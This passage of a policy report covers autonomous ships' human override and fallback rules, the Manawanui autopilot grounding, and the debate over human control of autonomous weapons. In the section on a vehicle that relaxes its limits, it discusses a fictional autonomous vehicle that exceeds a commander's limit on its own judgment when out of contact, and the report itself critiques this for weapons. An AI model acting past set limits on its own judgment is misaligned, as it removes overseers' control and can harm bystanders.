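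Other chapters turn this into requirements for the equipment. The software should give operators accurate, timely and unambiguous information, with indicators that let them check at any time how well it is working. Operators should be able to take over or adjust what the system does quickly enough to minimise risk. An override of the navigation system should be simple to use, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls; Watchkeeper's crews had no such independent control.

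The code requires "ample time" for a person to understand the situation and take charge, but doesn't specify how long that is. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* uses expert knowledge to estimate how long an operator needs. Until there is an agreed number, a government can hardly tell whether a design meets the requirement. The government could ask each company to state a takeover time in the concept of operations and demonstrate it with ordinary operators who don't know when the test is coming.

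### The link and the remote operations centre

IMO's code says the connection should keep its full capacity after any single failure, so a ship would normally need at least two routes, such as a satellite and a mobile network. If capacity still falls, the most important data goes first, in an order the company has already set. A person or system must monitor the connection, and the ship should enter a fallback state "when necessary". The rule is stricter after a security incident, when a ship that loses communication should enter a fallback state and stay in it until secure contact returns. If intruders get into the centre's systems, staff should be able to disconnect the centre from the ship.

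A remote operations centre needs a certificate for every ship it operates. It must have secure premises, reliable communications, enough qualified staff and tamper-proof records, and its failure must not put a ship in danger. Its operators must be at least as qualified as the existing international convention requires seafarers to be, with additional training in remote operation and on the particular ship. They have to know whether the link is working, which systems they can control, and whether the ship has left its operational envelope.

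Only one place may control a ship at a time, and both the ship and the centre should show clearly which one. During a transfer, all the necessary information has to be handed over, and the ship must stay under control. Keeping it under control may be the hardest part, as the switch between consoles at Nogales showed.

### A ship crossing ahead

Suppose the container ship in the table is heading north at 12 knots with its software steering. Another vessel is approaching from the right, and both will reach the same point, three nautical miles ahead, in 15 minutes. The international collision regulations still apply to autonomous ships, and they require the container ship to keep out of the way. Its software plans to turn right and pass behind the other vessel. The operator ashore sees the plan and has no objection, but then both communication routes fail.

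For two minutes, the ship stays within its envelope and carries on as normal. Then, 2.6 miles from the crossing point, it enters its fallback state. The ship is supposed to notify its remote operators, but the message can't reach them. They can see that the link is down and work out from the time elapsed that the fallback has begun. They can't override the software or use the ship's radio to talk to the other vessel, though they might reach that vessel through a coastguard station. The ship makes its turn, passes behind the other vessel and waits in open water for the link to return.

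This ends well because the fallback includes avoiding collisions. If the fallback were only to stop, the result would depend on when the link failed. A ship that needs 1.5 miles to stop would halt well short of the crossing point if it began stopping 2.6 miles away, but would drift slowly across the other vessel's path if it began one mile away.

Stopping could also be a mistake if the other vessel came from the left. That vessel would have to give way, and the container ship would normally have to hold its course and speed so that the other crew could judge where it was going. If that crew turned to pass behind the container ship just as it stopped, they might steer straight towards it. The code calls for a fallback that avoids harm to other ships, so in traffic the fallback has to take account of what those ships are doing.

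Even a good fallback leaves out anything only the master knows. Suppose a minute before the link failed, the master had agreed by radio that the other vessel would slow and let the container ship go first. The software might detect the vessel slowing, but it would have no record of the agreement and could still turn towards the vessel to pass behind it as planned. The two ships would probably still avoid each other, but neither would be moving as the other had predicted.

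The master remains responsible throughout, even for a turn the master couldn't see or stop. This is fair for decisions the master could make, such as approving the voyage plan or sending the ship into busy water with an unreliable link. It is harder to justify if the software misjudges the turn. Under the code, companies that develop or operate the software should also be accountable for its performance, but the code doesn't settle how to divide the blame.

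### Can a supervised ship be autonomous?

Friedman (2026), a specialist in the law of the sea, sees a contradiction in the code in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which she based on an advanced draft. The code defines autonomous equipment as equipment that determines its actions without human intervention, yet requires people to oversee and control the ship. She doubts that any function could be completely autonomous under these rules. She is also unsure whether a remote centre could run without people. An unstaffed centre would conflict with IMO's statement that people are at the core of the operation, but a ship run from a staffed centre might not count as autonomous.

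A person can supervise a function without intervening in it. The adopted definition covers processes and equipment that work without intervention "under specified conditions", and those conditions can include a person who is ready to step in. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a planned example, a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be empty only in low-risk conditions, such as on the open ocean. Software would choose the course by itself for hours at a time, while a master elsewhere on the ship remained responsible for it. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, writes that the industry has moved away from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones. Kei is a vice president of ABS, which checks ships against technical standards and is a partner in the ore carrier project.

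This answers the objection about definitions, but the code also says operators should "always" be able and prepared to take over without risk to the task. A remote operator can't do this when the link is down, and a master who has been asleep can't do it immediately. The requirement makes more sense if the time test sets the limits of the envelope, so that software handles whatever a person would be too slow to deal with, and a binding version of the code could state this.

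Friedman also gives a reason to keep people involved. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats pollution as something humans do, so a spill that software caused without human intervention might not count as pollution. That is harder to argue when a master is responsible for the ship.

### What operators lose when they leave the ship

*Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) draws on 44 maritime professionals and covers ferries, remote centres and related workplaces, mainly in the Nordic countries. Engineers said they often noticed a fault from an odd sound or smell, such as burning insulation, before any alarm went off. Navigators relied on the ship's motion and on judging the angle of other vessels by eye. An operator ashore lacks these cues unless sensors measure them and screens display them.

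The screens were not a good substitute. One remote centre had up to 13 at each workstation. On one hybrid ferry, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. On another, a blackout could set off hundreds of alarms at once. Participants also worried about a "carryover effect", in which an operator who switches between ships assumes that what is true of one is true of another. For example, an operator might remember that the battery is full when it was the previous ship's battery that was full.

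Handover was poorly defined too. One company planned to let captains keep their authority at first and gradually expand the centre's role, but it had mostly not worked out how control would pass between them. Some navigators wanted people on board to keep control of manoeuvring, while some fleet engineers wanted the centre to have it from the start. Leaving this vague is dangerous because Zhang and colleagues found in their review that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. The code's rule of one master at a time settles who is responsible, but each company still has to decide when and how the master changes.

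The researchers also saw a centre lose its connection during a visit. Remote pilotage specialists thought a delay of more than about a second might be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres, which suggests that a slow connection can be a problem long before it fails.

Man and Persson work for ABB, which sells ship automation, and their participants were mostly describing a job that hardly exists yet. The study records what experienced people expect to go wrong but doesn't measure how often it will. The participants' concern about losing direct sensory contact with the ship is credible because they have already caught faults that way. Engineers could restore some of that contact by sending sound and vibration ashore, although an operator with six ships couldn't listen to all of them at once.

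### Manawanui: a mode error with everyone aboard

On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy's survey ship HMNZS Manawanui ran onto a reef off Samoa with 75 people on board. It would be outside the IMO code because it was a naval ship. Its full bridge crew could see where they were heading and feel the ship move, but the head of the navy said in NZDF's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024) that they didn't realise the ship was still in autopilot.

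*Court of Inquiry*, the New Zealand Defence Force's final report, reconstructs the grounding from the ship's voyage recorder. The ship was surveying the seabed close to the reef, and the officer in charge had been switching between autopilot and manual control. At about 18:13, the ship went back into autopilot on a heading towards land. Less than two minutes later, the officer tried to turn right to stay in the survey area, but the two thrusters, which swivel to steer the ship, didn't respond.

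The officer told the supervisor that there was "no steering to starboard", and they concluded that they had lost control of the thrusters. They tried a bow thruster, then ordered full power astern. This would have slowed the ship in manual control, but it was in autopilot, so the thrusters took up the extra power and kept pushing forwards. The ship sped up from about 6 knots to 10.7 and hit the reef at 18:17:59. It travelled another 365 metres, grounding several times. Nearly ten minutes after the first impact, somebody asked, "do you want to take it out of auto now?" The crew had control again within seconds, but they couldn't get the ship off the reef. Everyone abandoned ship safely, and it caught fire and sank.

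The crew had just over three minutes between the first failed turn and the impact. The first step in the drill for a thruster failure was to take the ship out of autopilot, so they didn't need the right diagnosis. The court found no evidence of a steering fault or loss of power. It said the direct cause was a series of human errors: putting the ship on a heading towards land, leaving it in autopilot, and not starting the drill.

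The crew on board could tell that the ship wasn't turning, but not why. When orders have no effect, a ship in autopilot feels much the same as one with broken thrusters. An operator ashore could make the same mistake, and might take longer to recognise the danger. The ferry study suggests the risk is not unusual, since its participants described automatic mode changes during critical approaches with no alarm.

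Poor preparation made the error more likely. NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists 12 contributing factors, including training, supervision, haste and distraction. Neither the captain nor the supervisor on the bridge held the endorsement required for that ship. The officer in charge held it, but the court found that the officer had not completed the training required for it.

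Better training would probably have helped, and a different control design might have too. Uber's test car disengaged its self-driving system as soon as the operator turned the wheel, whereas Manawanui's autopilot held the ship's heading while an officer ordered full astern. A ship could release its autopilot when someone makes a large movement of the controls, and sound an alarm so that an accidental knock doesn't leave it without anyone steering. The simple, immediate override in the IMO code wouldn't be enough by itself, because Manawanui's crew could disengage the autopilot but didn't know they needed to. The code's requirement for indicators of what the system is doing addresses the problem more directly, provided that designers make the mode impossible to miss.

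### Towards a binding code

IMO's timetable gives governments several years to find out how the voluntary code works:

- In December 2026, the safety committee is due to set up a working group to plan an "experience-building phase".
- In 2028, work is due on a mandatory code, based on the voluntary one and what governments have learned from it, and on a new SOLAS chapter to give it legal force.
- By 1 July 2030, IMO expects to adopt the mandatory code.
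- On 1 January 2032, it would come into force.

The experience-building phase will be most useful if governments collect the same data from every ship: how often links fail and for how long, how often ships enter a fallback state, and how long operators take to assume control. The code calls for ships to keep at least 30 days of records detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions. But companies only have to hand these over to governments and accident investigators on request, so governments will have to request them without waiting for a collision.

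## Autonomous weapons: the dispute over human control and human command

Under the shipping code, a master on land is responsible even for a turn that the master couldn't see or stop. Governments have argued for more than a decade over whether a military commander can likewise be responsible for an attack that the commander couldn't see or stop. The US defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", and other countries have largely followed this definition. The British campaign group Article 36 (2024) points out that the person who launches such a weapon may not know what it will hit, or exactly when and where.

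Weapons that arguably fit the definition have existed for decades. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that finds and attacks enemy radars. It also describes the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly choose and attack a target when the drone's radio link is jammed.

### A phrase from a campaign

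*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by Article 36 on autonomy in British weapons. By 2014, the phrase was central to UN talks on autonomous weapons. Supporters and critics of these weapons could both accept it as an aim, partly because nobody had defined it. The United States objected that the phrase was too subjective and vague to apply.

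At a minimum, human control is not "meaningful" if the operator presses a button whenever the computer recommends it, as Patriot crews came close to doing in 2003. Article 36 wants any treaty to cover weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation, so that a state can't avoid the rules by adding a button for an operator to press.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. A driver who would brake for a child has such a process, while a driver having a seizure doesn't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for a machine and the people around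 it:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- **Tracing:** its conduct can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

Suppose a fisheries agency sends an unarmed patrol vessel into a marine reserve to photograph any boat that fishes there. The satellite link fails, and the vessel comes across a trawler on fire. The agency wants to catch illegal fishing, but it would want any vessel to put helping people in danger first. The patrol vessel tracks the agency's reasons if it stops taking photographs, calls for help on the distress frequency and releases a life raft, even though nobody at the agency knows about the fire. It fails to track those reasons if it keeps taking photographs because its software has no category for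 a boat in distress.

Now suppose the vessel missed the fire because it could detect only radio distress calls, and the trawler's crew had fired a flare. The officer who sent the vessel thought it could recognise flares. The engineer who built the detector knew it couldn't, but didn't know the agency would use it among small boats without radios. Each lacked information needed to foresee the failure, so neither fully meets the tracing condition. The agency could have corrected this before launch by explaining the detector's limits to the officer.

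Neither condition requires a working link, so a vessel out of contact can be under meaningful human control. Having an operator watch a vessel does not guarantee such control. A link would let the operator notice the fire and redirect the vessel, but only if the operator looked at the right picture in time.

Tracking is much harder to test than tracing. An agency can stage 50 emergencies and check how the vessel responds, but the vessel also has to respond sensibly to emergencies the agency didn't stage. People may also disagree about whose reasons are relevant. With weapons, the law settles part of this, because it forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are surrendering. A drone that recognises tanks by their shape can't track the second rule if the crew has just climbed out with their hands up. The same drone might meet the condition if it attacked only radar decoys on an empty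 test range, so whether it meets the condition depends on where a commander uses it as well as on the drone itself.

### What the US directive requires

American policy uses the term "human judgment" instead of "human control". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the original version to November 2012. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a phrase that does not appear in it.

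The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the setting. A person has seconds to think when defending a ship against incoming missiles, but may have days when planning a strike on a bridge.

The most concrete requirement is that a weapon must complete its attack within the period and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions before continuing, so a weapon that is out of contact has to stop.

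An example from Just Security shows why such limits matter. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack only targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. Just Security finds it unclear whether the swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one. At 30 kilometres per hour, a tank could have driven 10 kilometres in any direction, so the swarm might have to search 314 square kilometres. After 40 minutes, the area would be four times as large. The commander who approved the attack had looked at one formation and knew little about who else was in an area that size, so a short time limit keeps the attack close to what the commander considered.

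Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons, outside a few exempt categories, before development and again before use. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart for the review and a working group to manage it, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that officials can waive the review and that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. The Pentagon won't discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore can't tell how demanding the process is in practice.

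Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on policy as much as on hardware. Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, according to Just Security. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. A military that dropped this requirement would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, perhaps without changing its hardware.

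Under the directive, a commander sets the purpose, area and time of an attack, and an approved autonomous weapon may choose targets within those limits. Operators must have a clear way to deactivate the weapon, although they cannot use it without a communications link. The 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from selecting new targets when communications failed.

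### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. The deadline was 3 September, but there was no public report of a new version by early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) aims to speed up the military's use of AI and to keep it under the chain of command. It calls for both "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and "steerability", defined as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue a set of objectives. Controllability needs a link during the mission, but steerability can come entirely from work done beforehand, so a weapon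 out of contact could be steerable in this sense without being controllable.

The memorandum also says that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system that the military depends on. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that earlier in the year Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon retaliated. Such safeguards give the supplier some influence over what a commander can order, and the memorandum is an attempt to remove that influence.

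US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. The senator argued that 90 days might be too short to study the risks, and that an enemy might trigger an accident to make a host country restrict American bases or flights. The Patriot shootdowns support the first concern, since testers had known for years that the computer could misclassify aircraft.

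### The case for human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing the idea of control with command. They take meaningful human control to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. In their view, a military that required this would be buying autonomous machines and then preventing them from acting autonomously. An enemy can jam the link that the operator relies on, and waiting for a person gives up the machine's advantage in speed. They also argue that armies assign responsibility through command, which doesn't require constant supervision of subordinates.

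They base their alternative on mission command, which the Prussian army developed about 150 years ago and NATO has made its overall philosophy of command. For example, a commander might order a company to hold a bridge so that a supply column can cross at noon, and let the company decide how. If the enemy destroys it at ten, a good company commander looks for another crossing instead of staying to guard the destroyed bridge. Australian doctrine calls this "disciplined initiative" and treats it as a duty.

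The researchers compared six principles of mission command with what machines can do, and revised a 2020 assessment by the analyst Robert Bunker.

| Principle | Bunker's answer | Hepworth and colleagues' answer | What a machine would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | Earn the commander's confidence, without trusting the commander in return |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense | Hold a working model of the mission and its limits |
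| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Use the purpose and limits to guide its choices |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Work out how to reach the stated result |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | Solve problems that the orders didn't mention |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Estimate risks and compare them |

The dispute is partly about words. Hepworth and colleagues reject a kind of control that requires constant oversight, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions don't require it either. A machine that reliably followed its commander's intent would largely satisfy the tracking condition. The two approaches differ more on tracing, because Hepworth and colleagues place accountability in the military unit and its chain of command, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look for a person who understood the machine.

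### A vehicle that relaxes its limits

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

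The vehicle first slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% and needs no approval. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through because the vehicle is in a dead zone. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the commander's intent was to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay. The commander's approval arrives when it is already partway round.

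The researchers present this as what a good human subordinate would do. They are probably right in this case, because the detour takes the vehicle only 48 seconds over its limit on a 40-minute journey and the soldier is stable.

The same reasoning is dangerous in a weapon. Suppose an armed vehicle may attack only inside a certain square on the map, and its target drives 300 metres beyond the edge. The link is down, and destroying the target would serve the purpose of the mission. If the vehicle may relax its limits when it can't reach the commander, as Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle may, it might attack, even though the commander drew the line there because a village begins on the other side. Under the American Directive 3000.09, the loss of contact would end the weapon's permission to continue, and it would have to stop.

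A commander could combine the two rules by marking each limit as flexible or absolute. The ambulance's 5% would be flexible, and the edge of the square would be absolute. This would keep much of the benefit of initiative, but the commander would have to foresee which limits matter most, and the machine could still do harm that no limit covered.

### Can a machine be a subordinate?

The most serious objection to extending mission command to machines is that it works because subordinates are people. An officer who needs to build another crossing knows that the commander wouldn't want a school demolished for it, even if the order didn't mention schools, but a machine might not infer that limit.

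A machine cannot bear blame. A commander can safely delegate to an officer partly because the officer knows that exceeding an order can lead to a court martial. If nobody can punish a machine, the commander must take blame that a subordinate would normally share, or part of that blame will fall on no one.

Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust is impossible, but argue that a commander needs only justified confidence in the machine, which can come from testing, certification and training together. The machine doesn't have to understand the mission as a person does, as long as its model of the mission leads it to act within the commander's intent. They don't expect anyone to predict its every action. Instead, they want designers to build in constraints and preferences that reflect the law, ethics and doctrine that guide the commander.

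They also reject the idea that autonomous weapons leave an accountability gap. People decide to design, buy, approve and launch a weapon, so there is always a chain of human responsibility and the machine doesn't need to bear blame.

This answers the claim that nobody would be responsible, but it doesn't show that the person blamed could have foreseen what happened. A commander who launches an untested weapon clearly deserves blame, but the case is much less clear for one who uses a certified weapon as instructed and sees it fail in a situation the certification didn't cover. The tracing condition is rightly stricter here, because it gives militaries a reason to make sure somebody understands the weapon before launch.

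Their reply about intent is weaker. They acknowledge that nobody has measured, or even defined, a machine's understanding of a mission. That makes such understanding hard to certify, and the "yes" in their table premature. Their story isn't evidence, because they wrote its vehicle to choose well. A better test would give human officers and machines the same orders, then confront both with surprises such as a surrendering enemy or a destroyed bridge. Commanders could judge how well each response matched their intent without knowing whether it came from an officer or a machine. Without such results, a military has a much stronger case for delegating an ambulance's route than for delegating the choice of whom to attack.

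### Prohibitions or existing law

Campaigners want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The campaign group Article 36 wants to prohibit any weapon that lacks meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that nobody can be properly accountable for a weapon that lacks such control, and that users must understand how the weapon works. This position is close to the tracing condition. More than 70 states supported using the UN group's draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

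The United States and Russia are among the states that oppose new binding rules. They argue that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, is enough because it already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Turkey's delegate takes a similar position in a United Nations transcript, saying that the group's references to human control set no new legal standard, don't require constant direct control, and shouldn't lead to a binding treaty.

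The resisting states reasonably argue that the law should judge a weapon by its effects. If an autonomous weapon hit fewer civilians than a frightened soldier would, a ban could lead to more deaths. But existing law places duties on states and people, not on machines, and it doesn't specify how well a commander must be able to predict a weapon's behavior before launching it. Without an agreed standard, each state decides, often in secret, what level of human judgment is appropriate. A treaty could set a minimum without banning every autonomous weapon, for example by limiting how long and how far a weapon may search for a target.

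### The wording in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a draft under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The draft refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than "meaningful human control", combining "judgement", the word the Americans prefer, with the campaigners' preferred word, "control".

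A November 2024 version would have prohibited using autonomous weapons without such judgement and control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 draft of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* also says that states should not acquire autonomous weapons they can't use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures.

The phrase leaves open when a person must exercise the judgement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked states whether someone must always oversee the selection of a target, or whether control can sometimes come earlier. Much the same question divides human control from human command. If control can come earlier, a commander who sets the type of target, the area and the time may have done enough. Otherwise, no weapon may choose a target while out of contact.

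The chair later moved the phrase from the part of the draft that restates existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains. The move could suggest that the phrase creates a new duty, which may be why Turkey put on record its view that it does not.

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report left out some of the progress in the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The organization urged the convention's review conference in November to start those negotiations.

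*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the convention's 128 member states couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. They agreed to begin developing international rules but left open whether the rules would be binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) and *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) both attribute the weak result to American and Russian opposition. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that the experts have two years to write a text.

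The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a binding text again when the two years end. States that want a ban could negotiate their own treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. That treaty could have much stricter wording, but it wouldn't bind the countries that stayed out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.
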